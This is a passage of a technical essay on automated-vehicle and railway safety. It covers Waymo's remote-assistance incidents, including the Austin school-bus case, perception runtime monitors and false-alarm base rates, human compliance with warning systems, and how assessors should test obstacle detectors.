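Remote assistants also can't prevent a sudden collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl hurried into the road between two queuing vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 27 km/h braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo leaves it to the car to avoid such collisions and doesn't present its assistants as a safeguard against them.

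### The school bus in Austin

Eleven days earlier, a remote assistant had given a wrong answer in Austin, Texas, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

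The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

Waymo already had a problem with school buses. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says similar incidents had likely happened before. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

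Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could wrongly determine that a car stopped for a bus was blocking it, and move the car to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It finished installing the corrected software on 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

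The recall report does not mention remote assistance. The fault it describes can occur without human error, because the software makes the car move. In Austin, though, the car moved after a person answered a question it had sent. The same fault could still have contributed there, for example if the software was already likely to move the car, but the NTSB has not said so.

Incidents continued after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus violations it had identified came after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wants to know what caused the violations and whether the remedy was adequate. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was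 crossing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March 2026 gives no cause for the Austin incident. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. (Phil Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years.)

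### Why did the assistant answer "No"?

Until the NTSB finishes its investigation, every explanation is a hypothesis. One possible explanation is the question's wording, which combines two judgements, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could therefore mean that the assistant saw a different kind of bus or that the lights seemed to be off. The NTSB doesn't say whether the assistant could answer "I can't tell".

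The view may also have been poor. The bus was on the far side of the road, and cars were passing between it and the Waymo. A strobe light is dark for part of each cycle, so a still picture or a video with a low frame rate can miss the flash. That would not explain why the assistant overlooked two stop arms, which don't flash. Something may have hidden them, or the image may have been too small or blurred. The NTSB has not described what was on the assistant's screen.

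The other drivers may have misled the assistant. Four cars had illegally passed the bus by the time the assistant answered. Since people normally stop for a bus with active signals, anyone unsure about the lights could reasonably take the traffic as evidence that they were off.

Time pressure may also have contributed. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and the car was stopped in a traffic lane. The assistant may have expected the bus's signals to be off. If they are off in most such requests, "No" is usually the right answer, and people are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears.

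Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated pictures. Both explanations seem less likely. Waymo's assistants without American licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. A delay of 150 milliseconds could matter only if the signals had come on a moment before the answer. But the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, and several cars had passed since. A frozen or badly degraded picture remains possible.

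Waymo could test most of these explanations. It already trains its assistants on playbacks of recorded events, so it could show many of them the Austin scene with the question reworded, the passing cars removed or the picture sharpened, and count the wrong answers. The test would also have to include buses with inactive signals.

### Can the vehicle reject bad advice?

All seven companies say the vehicle remains responsible for safety and won't follow dangerous advice. In its reply to Markey, Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not follow advice that was dangerous or no longer fitted the scene, even if its staff were working from outdated pictures. Markey's office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance.

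The assurance is most convincing when the assistant suggests a path, because the car can compare that path with what its sensors detect. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. But in Austin, the assistant was answering a question about what the scene meant. The car had sent the question because its software had not settled it, so the car may have had little basis for rejecting the answer.

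The car could still have allowed for the possibility that the answer was wrong. Let p be the probability, before the answer, that the signals are active. Let m be the probability that the assistant says "No" when they are active, and s the probability that the assistant says "No" when they are not. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

pm / [pm + (1 − p)s]

Suppose the software is undecided (p = 50%) and the assistant is right 95% of the time in both cases, so m is 5% and s is 95%. If the assistant answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still 5%. If the software was instead 90% sure that they were active, the chance is 32%.

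If there is a 5% chance that the bus is active, moving off makes sense only if passing an active bus is less than 19 times as bad as waiting behind an inactive one. Waiting would take a few seconds, while passing could kill a child, so the car should stay where it is and rescan the scene or send the question to someone else. A second "No" from an equally accurate assistant would reduce the chance to about 0.3% if the two people's errors were independent. But they would probably make the same mistake if both saw the same blocked view through the same camera.

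The NTSB hasn't reported how confident the software was or how it weighed the answer, but the car had stopped correctly and started moving again after receiving bad advice. The companies have planned carefully for times when no advice arrives. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the road, and Waymo's cars are designed to find a safe place to stop if the connection fails. A wrong answer doesn't trigger these fallbacks, because the software treats it like any other answer.

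Waymo points out in its recall report that the sensors that detect people and avoid collisions keep working while a car passes a bus, so the Austin car might well have braked for a child in its path. But drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may run out too late for anyone to brake, as the Santa Monica crash illustrates. So checking that the path is currently clear is not enough to show that the advice is safe.

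### What the companies disclosed, and what they withheld

The companies' replies to Markey's inquiry differ widely, even on basic facts. The figures below come from those replies and from the companies' later correspondence with his office.

| Company | One-way delay | Length of shift | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | 12 hours | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 7¾ hours | No |
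| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not disclosed | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not disclosed | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | 7½ hours of active work | Yes, at up to 16 km/h |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | 9 hours | Only to clear a lane, at 3 km/h |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed | No |

The companies described their training at length. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility tests its recruits in simulation and then supervises them on private and public roads. Waymo's assistants must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. If they make a mistake, they immediately lose their certification until they have had more training. May Mobility also requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The research on long watches suggests that breaks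 are sensible for people who monitor vehicles continuously, but it applies less well to work made up of short, separate questions.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Waymo argued that people could learn little about its system from the raw number because the car resolves most requests itself. That is a reasonable objection to counting every request, but not to publishing how many requests a person answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This change in the mix of requests doesn't show whether the total rose or fell.

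Waymo disclosed that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Together they work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide about 400,000 rides in that time, so Waymo has at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time for each ride. The figures don't show how often assistants are needed. They could be giving three half-minute answers on every ride, which could make them hurry. They could also be giving one answer per hundred rides and waiting for most of their shift, which would give them little practice with any particular kind of scene.

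An average also hides sudden peaks. If a power cut disabled traffic lights and 300 cars requested help at once, 70 staff taking half a minute per request would not reach the last 20 cars for two minutes. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and, when necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more people or transfers work to another centre.

The most important missing figure is the error rate. Waymo commissioned an audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, which confirmed that its practices follow the industry's guidance on remote assistance. Its letter gives no figure for how often the answers are right. The consequences depend on both missing numbers:

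wrong answers = rides × answers per ride × error rate

If one ride in 100 required an answer that affected safety, and one such answer in 1,000 was wrong, Waymo's assistants would give four wrong answers a week. If both rates were ten times higher, they would give 400.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said there had been none. Waymo declined to answer publicly, while May Mobility and Zoox referred him to the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. The Austin incident would not appear in a list of crashes, because there was no collision. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, while in Atlanta someone has to be there to see it happen. Koopman thinks the cameras are why most of the reports come from Austin.

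## Can the system warn people that it cannot see?

Remote assistants and Level 3 drivers depend on runtime monitors, software that checks the perception system's output, to alert them when perception fails. A monitor could also warn a Level 2 driver when the system misses something. But monitors are sometimes wrong too, and people have to decide what to do both when a monitor gives a warning and when it doesn't.

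### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors use the confidence score that a network attaches to its answer. The network calculates a raw score for every label it has learned, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose the raw scores for an object are 5 for "vehicle", 1 for "person" and 0 for "buffer stop". The shares are e⁵, e¹ and e⁰ divided by their sum, which gives "vehicle" 98%. A cow with the same raw scores would also be labelled "vehicle" with 98% confidence, because softmax only compares the scores of the learned labels with one another. And if a detector misses a person completely, it draws no box around them, so there is no low score to serve as a warning.

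Engineers can get better estimates of uncertainty by running an image through several networks, or through one network several times with random parts switched off, and measuring how much the answers vary. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that these methods are still either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

Other monitors check for unfamiliar inputs. One method trains a second network to compress the training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image probably differs from those in training. This can reveal fog or a dirty lens, but how unfamiliar an image is doesn't reliably show whether the detector will make a dangerous mistake. A detector may cope well with an odd-looking building and still miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street.

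A monitor can also look for disagreement between sources, such as a camera and a lidar or a detector and a tracker. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman point out in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that this only works if enough of the sources are right. If every source misses the same person, there is no disagreement for the monitor to detect.

In an experiment linked to a German railway project, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) checked a person detector against either a second person detector or a detector of body parts such as heads and hands. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* reports results for three network designs tested on 11,691 everyday photographs. The second person detector flagged only 3% to 20% of the photographs in which the first had missed someone. The body-part detector flagged 40% to 44% of those photographs, and 77% to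 85% of its warnings were correct. The comparison isn't quite even, because the body-part detector's threshold produced more false alarms, but a check that looks for something different seems more useful than a second person detector.

### Learning to predict a miss

Engineers can also train a monitor on the detector's past failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The monitor, KGFP, compares YOLOv8's internal representation of an image with that of DINO, a general-purpose network trained on unlabelled images.

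YOLOv8 produces features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects. KGFP merges these and relates them to DINO's description, which may capture things about the whole scene that YOLOv8's features do not. Two small networks then reduce the merged description and DINO's own description to 64 numbers each. If we treat the two lists, a and b, as arrows in a 64-dimensional space, the safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

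s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. KGFP rejects an image that scores below 0.843. Two random arrows in a space with this many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so an input that neither network can represent meaningfully should normally trigger a warning.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 64,115 photographs of people to train KGFP and set its threshold. They labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed anyone in it and safe if it had found everyone. They set the threshold so that KGFP would wrongly reject 5% of the safe photographs, then tested it on 2,693 new photographs and on a separate set of images with rain, snow or fog.

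| | Everyday photographs | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| People YOLOv8 found in all images | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| People YOLOv8 found in the images KGFP accepted | 84.5% | 71.4% |
| Reduction in the share of people missed | 57% | 16% |

KGFP improves the figures by rejecting images in which YOLOv8 is likely to miss someone, not by finding the people it misses. YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the everyday photographs that KGFP accepted. With three monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, YOLOv8 found 65.1% to 65.5% of people, barely more than without a monitor, presumably because most of the people it missed were in ordinary scenes.

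Zimmermann and colleagues report that, given one unsafe and one safe everyday photograph, KGFP would rate the unsafe one as more suspicious 92.9% of the time. They don't report what share of the unsafe images it rejected, but we can estimate this from the 92.9% figure. If the suspicion scores for safe and unsafe photographs follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is about 2.1, and KGFP would catch roughly two thirds of the unsafe photographs while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones.

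These were not driving scenes, and a photograph counted as unsafe even if the only person missed was a harmless figure in the background. In bad weather, when a driver might most want a warning, KGFP removed only about a sixth of the misses. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of images, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, but its results show an average of 34.2%. KGFP also has to run two large networks on each image, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay.

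Ferreira and colleagues found that published tests of monitors give conflicting results. In an earlier study by the same group, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Why most warnings are false

Suppose perception is impaired in 1 of every 10,000 one-second intervals, or about once in three hours. A monitor catches 95% of these intervals and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million intervals, it produces these results:

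| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Perception impaired | 95 | 5 |
| Perception working | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 warnings (0.94%) are true. A driver would receive about 36 false warnings an hour. The absence of a warning is far more reliable, since perception is impaired in only about 1 of every 198,000 intervals without one.

This imaginary monitor has a d′ of about 4.0, much better than KGFP's. Its designers could raise the threshold until half of the warnings were true, but then, if the bell curves still describe such rare events, it would catch only about 54% of the impaired intervals.

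The share of correct warnings in a test can therefore be misleading. In one version of Schwaiger's experiment, 85% of the warnings were correct, but the detector had missed someone in more than a quarter of the photographs. If the detector had missed someone in only 1 of 10,000 photographs, about 1 in 680 of the same monitor's warnings would have been correct.

Designers could require a warning to persist for three seconds before the driver hears it. False warnings would then occur about once every 280 hours if false alarms in successive seconds were independent. That is unlikely, because an odd-looking building that triggers one false alarm remains in view and may trigger the next. The requirement also delays real warnings by two seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 60 metres.

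Knowing when failures are likely helps more. If perception is impaired in 1 of 100 intervals in dense fog, 49% of the same monitor's warnings in fog are correct. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, present a monitor that describes how operating conditions affect the perception system's reliability. A driver could use such an explanation to learn which conditions to worry about, although the researchers designed it mainly to support a safety case.

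### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is acting as if all is well when there is no warning. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and reported when its value left a safe range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and others had an aid that either was always right, gave 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

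| Aid | Time to report a failure after a true alarm | d′ for detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Gave false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Missed failures | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse than students with no aid.

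The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Their joystick control suffered even during those silences, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. False alarms may do this because they are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

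When the other aid missed a failure, its users accepted the lack of a warning only 5% of the time. That is encouraging, but they had been told to expect misses and encountered one in almost every other trial. A driver whose monitor misses a failure once a year would have much less reason to keep checking.

Road experiments on false alarms have produced mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings once some were false alarms, whether the system was more or less reliable. The article also cites simulator studies in which compliance changed little as the number of false alarms varied.

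### What airport screeners do with alarms

Airport screeners have worked with imperfect detectors for years. The detector draws a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be an explosive. In some countries, the screener then decides whether to send the bag for a manual search.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested screeners with three simulated detectors. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre, gives these results:

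| Detector | Explosives flagged | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were true | Alarms screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, but we can't judge from this alone whether the screeners did well. The columns would match just as closely if the screeners had followed every true alarm and rejected every false one. The screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, but with the first detector they ignored about half of the true alarms for bare explosives, which look like a harmless organic mass.

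Alarms are less often correct at a real checkpoint, where CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of X-ray images contain a simulated explosive, counting planted images and covert tests. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, so screeners would have even more reason to dismiss them.

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) gave 100 professional screeners the harder task of finding bombs inside laptops and other electronics. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the images without one. The last two rows are calculated from the others, and the final row assumes that a manual search finds every bomb.

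| | Electronics in a separate tray | Electronics left in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms followed | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms followed | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs caught by screener and detector together | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs caught if staff searched every flagged bag | 85% | 80% |

The screeners and the detector together caught fewer bombs than the detector flagged by itself. The problem with flagged bags seems to have been mainly one of criterion. Screeners could tell true alarms from false ones about equally well in both conditions, with a d′ of 1.3, but were more reluctant to follow an alarm when the electronics were in a bag. (These values come from group averages, so they are approximate.)

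Huegli and colleagues think screeners missed bombs that the detector didn't flag because they relied on it too much. That may be part of the reason, but screeners who had no detector caught a smaller share of bombs than the 54% in the table, so many of these bombs were hard to see. The detector left only four bombs unflagged, and those four may have been unusually difficult to spot.

Screeners' trust in the detector, as measured by a questionnaire, was not significantly related to how often they followed its alarms or relied on it when it gave none. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied miscues, in which the detector marks something harmless while a gun or knife lies elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who encountered miscues detected knives at a rate about eight percentage points lower than those whose detector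 gave false alarms only on harmless bags. Yet the groups trusted their detectors equally, at about 3 on a scale of 1 to 7, so asking them about trust would not have revealed the problem.

A bright box around a parked car on a vehicle display could similarly draw the driver's eyes away from an undetected pedestrian, but the screeners' results can't show how large the effect would be.

The researchers recommend that when fewer than half of the alarms are true, airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag for a search, or have the system send them automatically. CASRA cites simulations in which airports could search 5% of bags without extra staff. Screeners should still look at every image, because the detector misses some bombs and doesn't look for guns or knives.

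### Showing drivers what the car detects

Cars can show their uncertainty continuously instead of warning drivers only when it crosses a threshold. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, drivers who saw an uncertainty symbol had more time left before a collision when the automation failed. They also knew more about its fallibility and trusted it more. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts this with a study by Helldin and colleagues that displayed uncertainty as abstract bars. Those drivers also responded better, taking control sooner, but they trusted the automation less.

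Uncertainty displays don't always help. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes a simulator study in which 215 people watched videos while the car drove but had to be ready to take over. Seeing Machines, whose staff co-wrote the study, summarized it in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026). The summary says that the display alone may have reduced attention to driving and led people to misjudge the situation. Interrupting the video made people alternate between it and the road. Combining the interruptions with the display looked promising, but the company says more research is needed.

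Drivers may feel they can look away when a display shows low uncertainty. This is sensible if the display is accurate. But if the perception system makes an error with high confidence, the display shows low uncertainty when the driver most needs to watch.

A display that draws boxes around detected objects avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the car registering uncertainty. The driver can see that a pedestrian has no box. But the driver has to notice the missing box while watching the road, and after months of correct boxes may stop comparing the display with the road. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, drivers rated their own awareness higher with boxes. The researchers left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading drivers, so the study can't show whether a faint or flickering box would have helped.

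The information a display shows also affects how drivers anticipate events and rely on automation. He, Kanaan and Donmez found that takeover requests combined with information about the automation's capability made drivers rely on it more and made events harder for them to anticipate. When the display also included information about the surrounding traffic, it helped drivers anticipate events and rely on the automation appropriately. Drivers may need help understanding the traffic around them more than they need information about the state of the car.

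### When both safeguards fail together

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the dangerous failures and a driver who receives no warning misses 50%. If the two are independent, and the driver acts on every warning, both miss

5% × 50% = 2.5%

But if the driver misses every failure that the monitor misses, the figure is 5%. The average miss rates don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Fog or glare can make the errors overlap even if neither safeguard influences the other. Suppose 10% of failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses 32% and the driver 95%. In clear conditions, they miss 2% and 45%. The overall rates are still 5% and 50%, but both now miss

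10% × 32% × 95% + 90% × 2% × 45% = 3.9%

That is over 50% more than the independent estimate, and most of these failures happen in fog. This pattern seems realistic, because KGFP had weaker results in bad weather and the regulator has alleged that Tesla's monitor failed to detect glare and fog. Using radar to check the camera's detections could reduce the overlap, because fog affects radar less than it affects a camera or a driver's eyes.

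Drivers can also come to rely too much on the monitor. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes overreliance as a recognised cause of bad outcomes with decision aids. If drivers who get used to a monitor miss 90% of the failures it doesn't report, instead of 50%, then the monitor and the driver both miss 4.5% of all failures.

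Ignored warnings could do far more damage than any of this. If w is the share of true warnings on which drivers act, the share of failures that nobody handles is

95% × (1 − w) + 5% × 50%

The result is 2.5% when drivers act on every warning, 12% when they act on 90% of warnings, and 50% when they act on only half, much as the screeners did. The last figure is no better than the driver would do without a monitor. The car could instead slow down by itself at every warning, as the airport researchers' advice would suggest, but with a false-alarm rate of 1% per second it would slow down needlessly 36 times an hour.

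## How should assessors measure a perception system?

Assessors have to measure how often a monitor and a driver each miss a failure before they can calculate how often both miss it. Müller found that people's scores mix detection with danger, so ratings are a poor substitute for measurement. Assessors can instead decide before the test how to score errors, then record what the system detects and compare it with ground truth. People still have to label the scenes, choose how to weight the errors and judge the cases that labels can't settle.

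### Fixing the task, the conditions and the pass mark

"Find everyone near the track" and "stop for anyone the train would hit" are different tasks and need different tests. The European Union's common safety method for railway risk assessment (CSM-RA) requires a company that wants to introduce a new system to define in writing the system's purpose, functions, boundaries and environment, and the assumptions that limit the assessment (European Union, 2013). An independent body then checks the company's work.

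The operating conditions need measurable limits. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that inspects photographs of welds. The experts for that system specified the image brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to five millimetres. "Good visibility" on a railway could similarly become a minimum light level and a minimum distance that a driver can see.

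Labellers create the ground truth by marking every person in the recordings, preferably without seeing the detector's output, which could draw their attention to some figures and away from others. They need rules for borderline cases, such as a person in a car or someone with only a foot showing. If the labellers overlook the same distant figure as the detector, the miss isn't counted and the detector's score is too high. Staged scenes with people at known positions avoid this problem.

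The pass mark determines how large the test must be. By the rule of three, a detector must be tested on about 300 people without a miss to meet a pass mark of 99%, or on about 475 if it misses one. Ten images of the same person do not count as ten people, because whatever hides that person in one image probably hides them in the next.

Assessors should report a separate result for each operating condition. A detector that finds 98% of people by day and 68% at night finds 95% overall if nine tenths of the test takes place by day. An assessor who sets an overall pass mark of 95% would approve it for night use.

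### Weighting misses by danger

An assessor who counts every miss equally can rate the more dangerous detector higher. In this invented example, two detectors process the same recordings of 1,000 people, and the assessor treats missing someone on the track as 20 times as bad as missing someone at a safe distance.

| | People in the test | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B | Weight of each miss |
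|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the track ahead | 100 | 6 | 1 | 20 |
| At a safe distance | 900 | 14 | 39 | 1 |
| Total misses | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | – |
| Weighted score (lower is better) | – | 134 | 59 | – |

Detector A misses half as many people, but its weighted score is more than twice as high, so it ranks worse. It would rank better if a miss on the track counted less than five times as much as a miss off the track. Because the ranking depends on the weight, assessors should fix the weight in advance and publish the unweighted counts beside the score, so that others can try different weights.

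The ranking also depends on only five more misses among the 100 people on the track, a difference that could be due to chance. A random sample of railway scenes would contain few people in danger, so the test needs extra scenes that show them.

Position alone is a crude measure of danger, so assessors could instead take the weights from the braking calculation by Kaul and colleagues, which gives the same result whoever does it.

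### Measuring how early the system detects something

Tagiew argues that failing to detect an obstacle on a railway is a matter of degree, because an approaching train has many chances to detect it and each later chance is less useful. Two common scores for object detectors don't account for this. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. It treats errors in all directions alike, although a small sideways error can make a person on the track appear to be off it. Mean average precision, which builds on intersection over union, scores detections in single images rather than over the train's whole approach.

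Tagiew proposes plotting the distance at which the system has detected a chosen share of obstacles, say 95%, against the number of false alarms per hour. Engineers can usually improve one at the expense of the other by changing the detection threshold, so each system produces a curve.

Which system is better can depend on what a detection triggers. Needless emergency braking blocks the line, and on many trains the driver can't release the brakes until the train has stopped. Tagiew cites a German project that allowed at most one such stop in 10,000 hours, but suggests that one needless use of the horn in 100 hours might be acceptable. A system with a longer range but more false alarms could therefore suit the horn, while one with a shorter range and fewer false alarms could suit the brakes. The article's curves are hypothetical, so they illustrate the method but don't show how real systems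 compare.

By the rule of three, confirming the limit for emergency braking would take 30,000 hours without a false alarm. One train would need almost three and a half years of continuous running, but a fleet could accumulate those hours much faster on ordinary journeys.

### Testing detection or collision avoidance

A detection test can find the faulty component, while a collision-avoidance test shows whether the whole train responds safely. A train that detects a person late may still avoid a collision because it is moving slowly, and a train that detects everyone may still hit somebody because it predicted their movement wrongly. The collision-avoidance test needs other measurements, such as whether the train stopped, how fast it was going on impact, when it sounded the horn and how often it braked needlessly.

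Müller and Schmidt's interviews with train drivers show why detection is not enough. When the drivers judged the risk of a collision, 13.6% of their statements were about the train's operation, especially its speed. Another 9.9% were about the infrastructure, such as curves and overgrown tracks.

Simple rules about danger failed on these pictures. Several drivers were not worried about a car standing on a level crossing, because they expected it to be gone when the train arrived, but were worried about another car that was still approaching. Some thought a small yellow object on the rail might be a brake shoe, which could derail the train. The picture with the most people, a suburban platform, received the lowest average danger rating, 1.9 out of 10.

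A scoring rule based on position would misjudge the two cars. In a recorded sequence, the assessor can check where each car was when the train arrived, which the driver had to predict. But braking for a child playing beside the track may have been right even if the recording shows that the child stayed there. For scenes like this, an assessor needs the judgement of people who know railways.

The interviews can help assessors choose scenes for a test, but they don't supply the weights. Müller and Schmidt did not test which cues predict collisions, and they point out that drivers may mention a cue often because it is easy to describe. They left the danger ratings out of their analysis because drivers could rate the same picture anywhere from 1 to 10, depending on the speed they imagined. Assessors who judge danger therefore need to know the train's speed and stopping distance.

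### Making human judgements more consistent

Assessors should have written criteria that specify which question they are answering and include examples of difficult cases. They can keep judgments about danger from affecting the detection scores by first recording whether the system detected each person and only then judging how much a miss mattered.

Müller suggests separate scales for merits and faults, or a scale with zero in the middle. Either would let an assessor give a detector credit for finding people in a difficult scene, which a scale that starts at "perfect" does not allow.

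Assessors also have to choose between rating sequences and rating single images. Müller's participants rated single images more leniently. Rating images takes much longer but can show the conditions under which the AI fails. Showing the images in random order would be fairer to a detector that processes each one separately, because an assessor could no longer recognise a blue patch as a person who had just walked behind a bush. Müller expects random order to make ratings more lenient, which may be undesirable in a safety audit.

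Using several independent raters reduces the influence of any one person. In Müller's first experiment, participants' average ratings for hard-to-see misses had a standard deviation of 13.6 points. One rater's average could therefore be 27 points from the group's, whereas the average of nine raters would usually be within nine points of it. But adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share, such as letting danger influence a detection score.

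The share of cases on which raters agree can be misleading when problems are rare. Suppose two assessors each flag 50 of 1,000 scenes as unsafe, but only 20 of these are the same scenes. They agree on 94% of all scenes, mostly because both leave the safe ones alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two assessors who each flagged 5% of scenes at random would agree on 90.5% of all scenes. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A low kappa suggests that the criteria are unclear. Assessors can also agree and be wrong, so the test should include some scenes with known answers.

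Assessors from different fields could find different problems. Müller cites earlier research in which experts from different disciplines evaluated the same technical system very differently. Averaging such scores would hide why they differ, so it may be better to ask AI specialists about detection and railway staff about the response a scene requires.

Müller tested only one of these measures, the choice between images and sequences, and only with laypeople. The separate scales, the random order and the comparison of AI and railway experts are proposals. Researchers commonly use several raters and measure their agreement, but Müller's experiments don't show how much this would improve a railway audit.

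### A train driver as the standard

Under CSM-RA, a company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose another. Tagiew wrote in 2023 that no standards existed yet for obstacle detection on main lines, which left comparison and explicit estimation.

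Tagiew puts the limit for accidents that kill one person at one per 10 million hours. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once in 5,000 hours and every miss is fatal. The system may then miss no more than one person in 2,000, and by the rule of three, it would have to detect 6,000 people without a miss to show this. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, write that the accuracy target for AI models is typically 80% to 99%. Even if 99% accuracy meant missing only one person in 100, the miss rate would be 20 times the limit.

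Comparing the system with a driver looks easier. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that a human driver can serve as the reference system. Under CSM-RA, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. The regulation's description of a system explicitly includes human elements. Tagiew and Balaji say experts agree that colour cameras are similar enough to human eyes. If the system's inputs differ from the driver's, the company must show that the system is at least as safe as the driver.

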